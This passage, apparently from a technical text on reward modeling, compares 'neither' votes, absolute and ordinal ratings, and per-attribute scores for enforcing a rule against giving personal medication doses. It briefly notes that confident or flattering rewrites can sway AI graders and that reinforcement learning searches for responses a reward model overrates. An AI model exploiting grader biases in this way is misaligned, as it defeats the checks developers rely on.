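The both-unacceptable option can make that distinction. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, build it into the reward model by treating "neither" as a third alternative with its own reward, $C(x)$. This reward is the standard a response must meet on prompt $x$. It can vary between prompts, since people demand more precision from a factual answer than from a poem.

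As in the derivation of the Bradley-Terry model, the rater perceives the value of each alternative with a random error that has a Gumbel distribution, and picks the highest. The probability of picking "neither" is then

$$P(\text{neither}) = \frac{e^{C(x)}}{e^{C(x)} + e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Subtracting $C(x)$ from all three rewards changes no probability, so it is possible to measure every response from that standard. "Neither" then has a reward of 0, and the formula becomes

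$$P(\text{neither}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The two responses' scores no longer share an unknown constant, because adding a constant to both would change how often raters reject them. The table shows two pairs with the same gap in scores.

| Rewards | First response | Second response | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| −2 and −3 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

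In both rows, raters who pick a response favour the first by the same odds, about 2.7 to 1. A plain comparison would record only those odds. The final column distinguishes the two pairs and also lets us calculate each response's reward, which equals its log-odds against "neither". For the first response in the second row, this is $\log(0.114/0.844) = -2$.

Raters would accept a response with a reward above 0 more often than not if they saw it alone. For a rule as serious as R1, the health company might want a stricter threshold. It could block any response with a reward below $\log 9$ (about 2.2), which fewer than nine in ten raters would accept.

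Rho and Lee tested the idea on a toy task. A small language model continued movie reviews, and a continuation was acceptable if a sentiment classifier classified its tone as positive. They simulated raters by adding Gumbel noise to the classifier's scores. They then generated continuations for each of 1,000 prompts and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. The reward model accepted 104 bad continuations when there was one per prompt and 210 when there were 32, because picking the highest score also picks out the largest overestimates. Generating up to 32 in two batches, with a threshold above 0 that rose with the number generated, cut the errors to 63.

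A threshold at 0 is too lenient when a system selects the best of many responses. The simulated raters followed the formula exactly, so the experiment can't show whether it fits people.

A rater who applies a policy faithfully would not behave as the formula predicts. Suppose every response on offer gives a dose and has a reward of −2. The formula predicts that a rater who sees one such response will accept it 12% of the time, but that a rater who sees ten will accept one of them 58% of the time. This is because it assumes each additional response has an independent chance of appearing good enough. A rater who knows R1 would reject all ten for the same reason. Rho and Lee consider the independence assumption tolerable for their setting but say that tasks with correlated alternatives need a richer model. For prohibitions, it is safest to treat the reward as a score whose threshold the developer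 must check against cases labelled by people who know the policy.

A vote to reject both responses also doesn't show which rule they broke. Raters might reject A and B for the dose, or two other responses for being wrong about side effects, and the votes would be recorded the same way. The option also records a violation directly only when both responses fail. If a rater sees D and A and picks D, the vote lowers A's reward but doesn't mark A as forbidden, since C would have lost to D as well. Raters must also know the rules. Glaese and colleagues noted that many of the people who compared Sparrow's responses had never done the task of judging its rules, and so might unknowingly have picked responses that broke them.

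### What happens to the rejections

Developers have often collected votes to reject both responses without using them to set a threshold. Wang and colleagues told raters to choose "Neither response is valid" only for egregious failures. In their example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco, and both answers are hours off. They then excluded all such votes individually, so a pair that some raters had rejected could stay in the dataset with only the other raters' preferences and no record of the rejections.

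Sparrow's training did use rejections. When raters marked every response as bad, Glaese and colleagues computed the loss as if there had been another, "phantom" option with a score of 0 and the raters had chosen it:

$$L_{\text{all bad}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}\Big)$$

Training reduces this loss by pushing the scores of all the rejected responses below zero. Rho and Lee use the same loss for a vote for "neither", but zero means something different in Sparrow. Sparrow's phantom appeared only when raters rejected everything. In an ordinary comparison, the chosen response had to beat only the other responses, so it didn't need a score above zero to win. A separate term in the loss kept the average score near zero, so a typical response scored about zero. If a typical response to a certain kind of question gives a dose, another response that does so can score above zero. During reinforcement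 learning, the researchers also rescaled the scores by their running mean and spread, which moved the zero again.

Studies of arena votes tend to drop the votes that reject both responses. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed votes on creative and everyday queries from Chatbot Arena, where users can label a pair "tie (both bad)". They removed the votes with that label, which left 10,794, of which 21% were ordinary ties. Two annotators then checked 50 of the remaining cases and found both responses acceptable in more than 92%. Starting from acceptable answers makes sense for studying differences in taste, which was their aim. But the 92% figure doesn't show how often users get two bad answers, because the study had already removed the cases in which users said so.

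The discarded votes are some of the most useful to a developer enforcing a rule, because they come disproportionately from prompts on which the current model usually breaks it. Removing them leaves the reward model short of data on the prompts where it needs data most. Rho and Lee point out that the share of "neither" votes also measures how good the model is. If that share is very high, they recommend improving the model, for instance by training it on more good example answers, instead of removing some of the "neither" votes.

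Discarding even some of the "neither" votes distorts the threshold. If a developer keeps only one in ten of them to balance the dataset, every estimated reward rises by $\log 10$, or about 2.3. A response with a true reward of −2 would then get an estimated reward of about 0.3 and pass. Discarding all the "neither" votes removes the zero point.

### Why force a choice?

Wang and colleagues forbade ordinary ties to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. A "neither" option also lets raters avoid choosing, which may be why they restricted it to egregious failures. A forced choice between two bad responses can also be informative. If one gives a dangerous dose and the other gives a standard dose with a warning, the order matters, and a vote for "neither" doesn't record it.

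Raters who are forced to choose between two responses may still have no preference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of pairs averaged out to no preference because raters disagreed, and the researchers dropped those pairs from training. Some raters wrote in their justifications that the responses were equally good, although they had to pick one. The instructions also told raters to prefer the shorter answer when everything else was equal, so some of the forced choices trained the reward model to favour shorter answers.

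These arguments are much stronger against ties than against rejections. A rater who calls A and B equally good may not have read them closely, whereas a rater who rejects both for giving a dose has applied R1. The developer can also keep both kinds of information by asking which response is better and whether the better one is fit to send. For A and B, the answers would be "A" and "no". If the rater has followed the policy's priorities, the "no" applies to B as well. Some reward models for harm use a safe or unsafe label on each response to set the sign of its score.

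## Scores on an absolute scale, and whether they agree with comparisons

A rater has to judge a response against a fixed standard to decide whether it is fit to send. An absolute rating records that judgement as a number on a scale, and the developer can decide in advance which scores count as forbidden. Ratings also require fewer judgements when there are many responses. For example, five responses to a prompt need five ratings, but comparing every pair takes ten comparisons.

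### Writing the policy into the scale

The numbers mean only what the instructions say they mean. Some scales have written anchors, which describe what each number stands for. Others are little more than a row of numbers with a word at each end. The health company could write these anchors:

| Rating | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a personal dose and breaks another rule |
| 2 | Gives a personal dose but breaks no other rule |
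| 3 | Gives no dose, but lectures the user and leaves out permitted information |
| 4 | Gives no dose, but does one of those two things |
| 5 | Breaks no rule, but is dull or hard to follow |
| 6 | Breaks no rule and is good |
| 7 | Breaks no rule and could hardly be better |

With these anchors, B gets a 1, A a 2, C a 4 and D a 7. The threshold lies between 2 and 3, so A falls below it even if nobody compares it with anything else.

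A reward model trained on such ratings with squared-error loss keeps the threshold, because its outputs are on the same scale as the ratings. Wang and colleagues trained one on helpfulness scores from 0 (not helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). Its outputs typically stayed within that range, so a developer could filter data with a fixed cutoff. Their best model trained on comparisons gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on a public benchmark, and these could be interpreted only relative to the rewards for other responses to the same prompt.

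Without good anchors, A and C are easy to confuse. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) used a 1-to-7 scale and described only its ends. A 7 meant the rater could not think how to improve the response, and a 1 meant the response was completely useless, could cause real damage, or both. On that scale, C deserves a low score for being useless and A for being dangerous. If a rater gives both a 3, the developer can't tell the over-refusal from the broken prohibition from the scores.

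Anchors become impractical as the policy grows. Seven levels are enough for three rules with a clear priority, but Sparrow had 23 rules, and no seven-point scale can describe every combination of violations. The rater also has to work out which rules a response broke before choosing a number, but the number preserves little of that information.

### Strict raters, lenient raters and crowded scales

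Two raters can read the same anchors and still use the scale differently. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational and psychological testing, describes how. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) contains a version fitted separately to people and to AI graders who scored summaries from 1 to 5. When rater $r$ scores item $i$ on quality $d$, the log-odds of a score of $c+1$ over a score of $c$ are

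$$\log \frac{P(c+1)}{P(c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is how good the item is, $\rho_r$ is the rater's severity, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on that quality, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to get from $c$ to $c+1$.

Suppose a response lies near the health company's threshold, and an average rater choosing between 2 and 3 picks 3 in 73% of cases. A rater one unit stricter picks 3 in 50% of cases, and a rater one unit more lenient picks it in 88%. Whether the response counts as forbidden then depends partly on who rated it. Comparisons avoid this problem because a rater's severity applies equally to both responses and cancels out.

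Raters also differ in how strictly they apply prohibitions. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same model to ratings of hate speech and finds that some raters needed a comment to be much more hateful than others did before they marked it as hateful. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) finds that AI essay graders differ in strictness too. Their order from lenient to strict was the same whether the researchers measured it against human scores or the graders' own average, and only the zero point changed. A statistical model can therefore show that one rater is stricter than another, but gold labels are needed to show which one is applying the policy correctly.

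Scores also crowd near the top. In the data that Bansal and colleagues collected, about 80% of the scores from both people and GPT-3.5 were above 4. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which covers 12 AI graders and 5,000 prompts, some graders gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to responses marked as rejected in the data. This crowding does not harm a threshold near the bottom, provided that forbidden responses get low scores, but it produces many ties and leaves only small score differences to train on.

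Averaging can hide a violation. Suppose ten people rate A on the health company's scale. Four notice the dose and give A a 2, and six miss it and give A a 6. Squared error trains the reward model to predict the mean, which is 4.4. Everyone gives C a 4, so A scores higher than C. A also scores well above the threshold, like a permitted response with a small fault.

### Scores as ordered categories

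Squared error also treats every step on the scale as the same size. On the health company's scale, the step from 2 to 3 separates forbidden from permitted, while the step from 6 to 7 reflects only a difference in polish, but a one-point error adds the same amount to the loss in both places. Ordinal models avoid this assumption by treating the scores as ordered categories and learning the boundaries between them.

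In the most common version, the ordered logit model, the reward model learns a boundary $\zeta_k$ between each category $k$ and the next one up. The probability that a rater gives a score $s$ of $k$ or lower is

$$P(s \le k \mid x, y) = \sigma\big(\zeta_k - r(x,y)\big)$$

and the loss is the negative log of the probability of the score that the rater actually gave:

$$L_{\text{ordinal}} = -\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_s - r(x,y)) - \sigma(\zeta_{s-1} - r(x,y))\big]$$

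The boundary below the lowest category is $-\infty$, and the one above the highest is $+\infty$. If the boundary between 2 and 3 is at −2, a response with a reward of −3 has a 73% chance of a forbidden rating, and a response with a reward of 0 has a 12% chance. Adding a constant to every reward would change these probabilities unless the boundaries moved with it. Ratings therefore define the distance between a response's reward and the threshold, which comparisons alone never do.

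Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out this model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* and applied it to comparisons graded from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The boundaries between grades divide up the gap between the two responses' rewards. The method is an alternative to the margin and scaled losses, in which the developer has to guess how much a "much better" should count. The researchers trained three small models on two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. The version that treats "better" and "worse" symmetrically had a modest advantage, with the highest average score in seven of the twelve combinations. Because the boundaries apply to gaps, a constant added to both rewards still cancels, so a developer who wants a threshold for single responses has to fit the ordinal model to ratings.

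One of their tests bears on severity. When they moved the labels by one level, the benchmark average barely changed (0.808 to 0.846, against 0.843 with the original labels), because the learned boundaries adjusted to the shift. That is reassuring for ranking but less so for a policy threshold, because if every rater is one level too lenient, the ranking can stay the same while forbidden responses end up in category 3.

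*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that outputs a probability for every score from 1 to 9. Training on comparisons raises the probability that a score drawn for the chosen response will exceed one drawn for the rejected response. Some responses are also labelled bad, normal or good, and training then shifts probability toward scores of 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, respectively.

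These labels anchor the scores, giving them a clearer meaning, but they did not improve the ranking of responses. Experts picked 100 good and 100 poor responses. The model trained without labels generally scored the good ones above 5 and the poor ones below, while the model trained with labels moved the good ones to 7–9 and the poor ones to 1–3. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. Average ranking accuracy hardly changed (74.2 to 73.9 across four benchmarks, for a model with 32 billion parameters).

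A full distribution could also reveal the violation in A. A reward model that reproduced the raters' split would put 40% of the probability on 2 and 60% on 6. The health company could then block any response with more than, say, a 5% chance of a 2 or lower, which would stop A and let C through. The ordered logit model can't do this, because one reward and a shared set of boundaries can't represent two distinct groups of raters. The model with nine probabilities can represent the split, but the researchers reduced each distribution to its mean in their experiments, which would give A a score of 4.4 again.

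### Do ratings and choices give the same order?

Bansal and colleagues ran an early test of whether ratings and choices agree on which response is better. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions, and collected ratings and choices from GPT-3.5. For 500 of the pairs, thirteen crowdworkers also rated single responses from 1 to 7, and thirteen others chose between the two responses or called them equal. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices, so that a 5 against a 4 counted as a preference and two 5s as "equal".

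| Ratings against choices | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| "Equal" in one format, a preference in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of pairs when people gave the feedback and on 58% when GPT-3.5 did. With GPT-4, tested on a smaller sample, they still disagreed on 50%.

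Most of this disagreement involves ties. When neither format produced a tie, people's ratings and choices favored different responses in 34% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Even with ties counted, though, agreement was only slightly better than chance. Given how often each answer occurred, chance alone would have produced agreement on 33% of the human pairs, so kappa is only about 0.11.

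The crowdworkers were also inconsistent within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared one worker's choice with the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting half a match when only one side said "equal". By the same rule, ratings and choices agree on 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or 63.1%. The two formats therefore agreed about as well as workers using the same format did. The comparison isn't exact, because the 63.1% figure pools three workers on each side, and pooled labels should be steadier than one person's choice. The format probably still has some effect, but much of the headline disagreement comes from noise and from how ties are counted.

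Ratings were noisy as well. On average, one worker's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points, enough to reverse the order of two responses that are one point apart. People don't always agree with themselves either. In the experiments for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time if their first preference had been strong and 59% if it had been slight. Those comparisons were about how a model should use what it remembers about a user, which is largely a matter of taste, so raters with a clear policy may be more consistent.

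Bansal and colleagues also collected 1-to-7 scores for two responses shown side by side. These scores ranked the responses differently from scores given to each response alone on 58% of 500 pairs, although the scale was the same. They attribute this to people attending to different qualities when they see a pair. Noise could explain the disagreement just as well, since a second round of single scores might also have differed from the first.

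Ties can explain much of the figure for GPT-3.5. It gave most responses a 5 or a 6, so 57% of pairs tied on ratings. When it compared two responses and its choice changed with their order, the researchers recorded "equal". Noise between workers can't explain the figure, because the researchers had set GPT-3.5 to give nearly the same answer every time.

The choice of format also affected which trained model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts. People then judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

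| Reward model trained on | When people chose between responses | When people rated them |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | +5.3 | +5.0 |
| Choices | +11.2 | +4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues concluded that each format favours models trained on it. The first column supports this, but the second shows a lead of 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with 553 prompts. A fairer reading is that training on choices helped when people chose between responses and made no clear difference when they rated them. A company that trains and evaluates with comparisons may therefore be measuring a gain that wouldn't appear with other kinds of judgement.

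### Both formats from the same raters

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the same raters scored two responses and then compared them, and their scores closely matched their preferences. The difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference, and 93.4% of strong preferences came with a difference of three or four points on a scale with a maximum of four.

The comparisons still captured differences that the scores missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. On a five-point scale, two responses can both deserve a 3 even though one is plainly better.

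Filtering raised the weighted kappa for the preferences from 0.489 to 0.843, and dropping the pairs that averaged out to no preference raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues compare this last figure with 0.791 for the helpfulness scores. The difference is weak evidence that comparisons are more reliable, because so much of the agreement came from filtering.

They then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 tasks. Each task pairs a response that should score higher with one that should score lower.

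| Training data | RewardBench | Safety tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Plain comparisons | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Comparisons with the scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Ratings first, then scaled comparisons | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 95.1 |

Extrapolation pushes the model's weights further in the direction the comparisons had already moved them. Ratings and comparisons performed about equally well once the loss accounted for preference strength, and using both worked better than using either alone. Converting ratings into comparisons was a poor substitute for collecting comparisons directly, since reward models trained on the converted pairs did relatively badly in early experiments.

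The correlation of 0.90 and the disagreement of 59.4% come from studies that measured different things. Wang and colleagues' raters saw both responses and had just scored them, so a preference that contradicted the scores would have contradicted their own judgement from minutes earlier. In Bansal and colleagues' study, different people gave the ratings and the choices, and those who rated saw one response at a time. Wang and colleagues also removed outlying votes and the most disputed pairs before they calculated the correlation. Small mismatches lower a correlation only slightly, whereas Bansal and colleagues' method would count all of the 45.5% of equal scores that came with a preference as disagreements.

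The high correlation therefore shows that one person can give coherent answers in both formats in one sitting. It doesn't show that a company could collect ratings this year and comparisons next year, from different people, and expect them to match.

RewardBench also doesn't settle which format is better for enforcing a rule. It scores a reward model on whether it ranks the right response first, so it doesn't test the threshold, which is the main thing that ratings add. The safety tasks mostly test whether a refusal ranks above an answer to an unsafe request, much like comparing C with A. A model could pass all of them and still give A and B scores above the health company's cutoff. HelpSteer2 also excluded unsafe content, so its raters rarely had reason to apply a prohibition like R1, and the safety results presumably depend a good deal on what the Llama model had already learned.

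### Newer tests, with people and with AI graders

In a matched design, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by rating them from 1 to 5, with five experts for each type of painting. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings. Kendall's W, which measures how similar several rankings are and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The advantage held when the researchers equalised the number of judgements, and it tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception, so it might be smaller for a rule as concrete as R1.

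Zhao and colleagues still needed the ratings, because comparisons alone could not place the ranking on the five-point scale. They used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points and used the comparisons to order the rest. Without these fixed points, the average difference between two ways of converting comparisons into scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 of a point. A health company could do something similar by adding to the comparisons a few responses that its own policy team has rated.

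AI graders' scores still conflict with their own comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared five-point scores with direct comparisons on 10,800 pairs and found conflicts in 23% to 37% of them, depending on the grader. As in the 2023 study, a tie in one format but not the other counted as a conflict. The researchers then asked for scores out of 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the grader gave it. For their most consistent grader, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. A finer scale produces fewer ties, so part of the original disagreement came from using only five points.

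*Pairwise or Pointwise?* by Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) is the study closest to rule enforcement. They wrote 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as how many paragraphs to write. For each prompt, they produced one response that followed all three instructions and others that broke one, two or all of them. They told four open-weight AI graders to judge the responses only by those instructions.

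The compliant response generally came first in both formats, especially when the other response broke several instructions. The researchers then rewrote the non-compliant responses in a more confident tone without changing their content. Comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the response broke only one or two instructions, while scores from 1 to 7 stayed about as accurate as before. The choice between A and C is similar, because one answer is confident and friendly but breaks a rule, and the other is dull but follows the most important rule.

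In a second experiment, the researchers took pairs of ordinary chatbot answers and rewrote the losing one to be more confident, wordier or more flattering. This flipped the verdict in about 35% of cases when graders compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored them. Scores were more stable partly because the scale is coarse, so a small bias may not move a score from 5 to 6. Scoring also handled ties better, which matters because a tie is the right verdict when both responses obey a rule. When two responses followed the instructions equally well, graders gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

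Some evidence favours comparisons over scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) summarises earlier findings that comparisons agree with human judges better than scores do, and that responses written to deceive a grader succeed more easily when the grader scores them one at a time. The second finding is a concern for reinforcement learning, which in effect searches for responses that the reward model overrates. Formatting rules are easier to check than most rules about content.

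Several of these studies trace the disagreement to pairs that are close in quality. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the gap between the two responses' ratings was smaller when ratings and comparisons conflicted. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two AI graders kept naming winners, and often changed their choice when asked again, even though their scores for the two responses differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such pairs matter least when the aim is to rank models, so inconsistency on them is a poor measure of a grader's quality.

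That argument doesn't apply to a policy. A friendly response that breaks a rule can be close in overall quality to a dull one that follows it. If A averages 4.4 and C averages 4, an analyst who looks only at the scores will treat the pair as a close call, just like a pair that differs only by a comma. The health company can find out how often this happens by including responses with known violations among those it sends to raters and checking how many of these violations score above the threshold.

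## Scores on several attributes and labels on parts of a response

The health assistant's responses A and C can get similar overall ratings, A because it gives a dose and C because it is useless. Separate scores for safety, tone and helpfulness distinguish these faults. A developer can also ask raters to mark the sentence that caused the problem.

These scores measure attributes, which are qualities a response has more or less of, such as clarity, but policies consist mostly of rules, which a response either follows or breaks. A response that gives a dose breaks R1 however many cautions it includes, but a rater might reasonably give a cautious one a 3 for safety and a careless one a 1. A developer who blocked everything below 3 would then let the cautious one through. Attributes fit better where a policy is about degree. R2 forbids lecturing, and it is probably easier to say how preachy a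 response is than exactly where advice becomes a lecture.

### How the main datasets divide quality

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 US raters score responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, with a written description of each score. The table gives shortened descriptions of the lowest and highest scores for each attribute, the final inter-rater agreement, and each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

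| Attribute | Score of 0 | Score of 4 | Weighted kappa | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Misses what the user wanted | Does exactly what the user wanted | 0.79 | – |
| Correctness | All wrong, or no attempt at the task | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | Language that children can follow | Language of an expert in the field | 0.43 | 0.18 |
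| Verbosity | As short as it can be | Very long for what the user asked | 0.55 | 0.06 |

For helpfulness, correctness and coherence, a higher score is better. Scores for complexity and verbosity only describe the response, and the best score may be in the middle of the scale. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to write responses with requested scores, they asked for a 4 on the first three attributes and a 2 on complexity and verbosity.

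An invented side effect and a missing warning are different failures, but both lower the correctness score. Raters could also tick boxes for particular faults, such as incorrect information, missing key information or a contradiction. They marked each response as a pass or fail for safety too. These extra items resemble per-rule judgements, but the reward models learned to predict only the five scores.

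At least three people rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Each rater scored both responses to a prompt, one after the other, to keep the scores consistent. Agreement on helpfulness was only 0.47 at first. It rose as the researchers clarified edge cases, kept the three closest ratings and removed disputed responses, which meant discarding about half the annotations. Agreement on coherence stayed low, perhaps because most responses were coherent (the average score was 3.6 out of 4) and so differed little on this attribute.

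*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 as the grader, which allowed a much larger dataset. For each of about 64,000 instructions, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each score. It saw all four responses at once and had to give a reason for each score. In a separate step, it wrote a critique and one overall score for each response.

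MultiPref, the dataset that ResponseRank used, splits comparisons, rather than ratings, into separate attributes. Raters say which of two responses is more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, and which they prefer overall. Kaufmann and colleagues describe it as 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two experts and two crowdworkers. A rater who followed the health company's policy could record A as more helpful than C, but C as more harmless and better overall. These labels show that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict and which one the rater put first, but like other comparisons they don't mark A as forbidden.

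### When attributes move together

Separate scores add information only to the extent that they differ. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so correctness accounts for about 89% of the variation in helpfulness, and a developer who knows one score can usually guess the other. The correlation was 0.85 in the first HelpSteer dataset, which used weaker models. Wang and colleagues think it rose because nearly all the newer responses were coherent, so helpfulness depended more on factual accuracy.

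Criteria usually agree in comparisons too. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, in which people compared two responses on four criteria and then overall. In 78% of the comparisons, one response won at least one criterion and lost none. When people named an overall winner in these cases, they chose the other response less than 1% of the time.

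In MultiPref, Pan and colleagues predicted each rater's overall preference from that rater's own answers on the three qualities, whenever those answers did not conflict. Across 2,707 judgements, the prediction was wrong 0.6% of the time. It was wrong 28.8% of the time when they used the average answers of the other three raters instead. Raters' own answers may fit their overall preferences so closely partly because some raters form an overall impression first and then score each quality to match. For a company with a written policy, getting raters to apply the same definitions is likely to matter more than adding another attribute.

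*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem in AI graders. A grader's judgement on one criterion can shift depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time, even though the response is the same.

As this would suggest, separate scores have had little effect on the accuracy of reward models. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-4's attribute scores and another on its overall scores, adding the same human data to both. The attribute version correctly predicted an average of 71.0% of human preferences across four datasets, against 69.9% for the overall version. Most of the difference came from one dataset. GPT-4 also scored attributes for four responses together but gave overall scores one response at a time, which may explain the small gain. In HelpSteer2-Preference, training on all five attributes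 gave a slightly lower RewardBench score than training on helpfulness alone (92.4 against 93.0).

On most prompts, a safe response is also a good one, so these averages are little help in judging how well a prohibition is enforced. The cases that matter are exceptions like A, which gets high marks for everything except safety. Only a separate safety score records that failure.

Wang and colleagues give another reason to score attributes separately. Longer responses tend to be more helpful, so a reward model trained on plain comparisons may learn to reward length itself. A model that also has to predict verbosity can learn to distinguish length from helpfulness.

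### Three ways to combine scores

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, so the developer has to combine the scores. The simplest way is a weighted sum. Let $h$ be helpfulness from 1 to 5, let $v$ be 1 if the response breaks R1 and 0 if it does not, and let $w$ be the penalty for breaking it:

$$R = h - w\,v$$

A has a helpfulness score of 5, B and D have 4, and C has 1. With $w = 2$, A's overall score is 3 and C's is 1, so the friendly answer that gives a dose scores higher than the refusal. C scores higher than A only if $w$ is more than 4.

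A developer can also set a hard threshold, blocking every response that breaks R1 and ranking the rest by helpfulness. A third method is to use a fixed priority order, comparing two responses on the most important criterion and moving to the next only if they tie.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $w = 2$ | D 4, A 3, B 2, C 1 |
| Weighted sum, $w = 5$ | D 4, C 1, A 0, B −1 |
| Threshold on R1, then helpfulness | D 4, C 1; A and B blocked |
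| R1 first, then number of other rules broken | D, C, A, B |

With $w = 5$, the weighted sum gives the order the policy requires. This holds for any pair in which only one response breaks R1, because helpfulness can differ by at most 4 points on this scale. If the sum also included tone, $w$ would have to exceed the largest possible combined advantage in helpfulness and tone.

This guarantee assumes that the violation label is always right. In training, $v$ is usually a reward model's estimate of the probability of a violation. Suppose the estimate is 0.4 for A, because many raters missed the dose, 0.1 for D, because it mentions the amount when it tells the user whom to call, and 0 for C. C then beats A only if $w$ is more than 10, and D beats C only if $w$ is less than 30. At $w = 50$, D gets −1 and C gets 1, so training would favour C, the over-refusal. The penalty has to be large enough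 to rank violating answers low even when raters miss some violations, but small enough that false alarms don't rank good answers below over-refusals.

A hard threshold avoids this trade-off with helpfulness but relies on the same estimates. A cutoff of 0.2 would block A and let D through. Its main weakness in training is that if every response to a prompt is forbidden and gets the same low reward, training doesn't favor any of them. The model may then keep giving doses until it happens to produce a permitted response. This isn't a problem for filtering data or blocking outputs, because the company wants none of those responses.

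### Who sets the trade-off?

The weights in published reward models usually come from benchmarks. To rank responses for further training, Wang and colleagues used

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

because these weights best separated good and bad responses on RewardBench. Safety is not in the formula. One example in the rating instructions concerns a user who asks how to treat eczema. The response says that eczema may be a sign of a tainted body and soul. The instructions mark it as unsafe and give it 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence, which makes a total of 2.0. A clear refusal would probably get 0, 0 and 4 under the same anchors, for a total of 1.8, so the formula would rank the insulting answer higher. A threshold on the pass/fail safety item would block it.

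An AI grader may make its own trade-offs between criteria if nobody specifies them. Pan and colleagues gave six open-weight models the exact results of comparing two responses on five criteria. The instructions told the models to name a winner only if one response was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and to defer if the criteria conflicted. They also prohibited counting criteria or inventing weights. With their reasoning modes off, the models got every case without a conflict right, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, they named the same winner after the researchers swapped the two responses, and it was always the response that won on more criteria. This is dangerous in a grader that enforces a prohibition, because a response that breaks the rule by giving a dose may win on every other criterion.

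When the rule was explicit, reasoning reduced the problem to two violations in 9,720 judgements. But when GPT-6.1-sol, a stronger model that also reasons, judged actual responses without a stated trade-off, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts. In 119 of those, its output didn't include the trade-off it had assumed. With the explicit rule, it picked no winners. The health company should therefore tell a grader that R1 comes first, or have the grader report only the separate scores, then combine them in code.

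Learning the weights from people's choices is possible but unreliable. Pan and colleagues took up to four conflicting pairs from each of 80 MultiPref raters and found the range of weights that could explain that rater's choices. No weights could explain the choices of two raters. For the others, the weights settled 110 new comparisons, but they contradicted the rater's overall preference in 16 of the 106 where the rater had one. On HUMAINE, the researchers set the range themselves, letting each of the four criteria count for between 20% and 40% of the total. This settled another 2.5% of comparisons and contradicted people's overall choice in 3.9% of those. Conflicts are rare in such data, but they are the cases that need a combination rule, and the rule is most often wrong on them. Pan and colleagues note that a weighted sum always lets one criterion compensate for another, so vetoes and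 priority orders need separate rules.

### A priority order in practice

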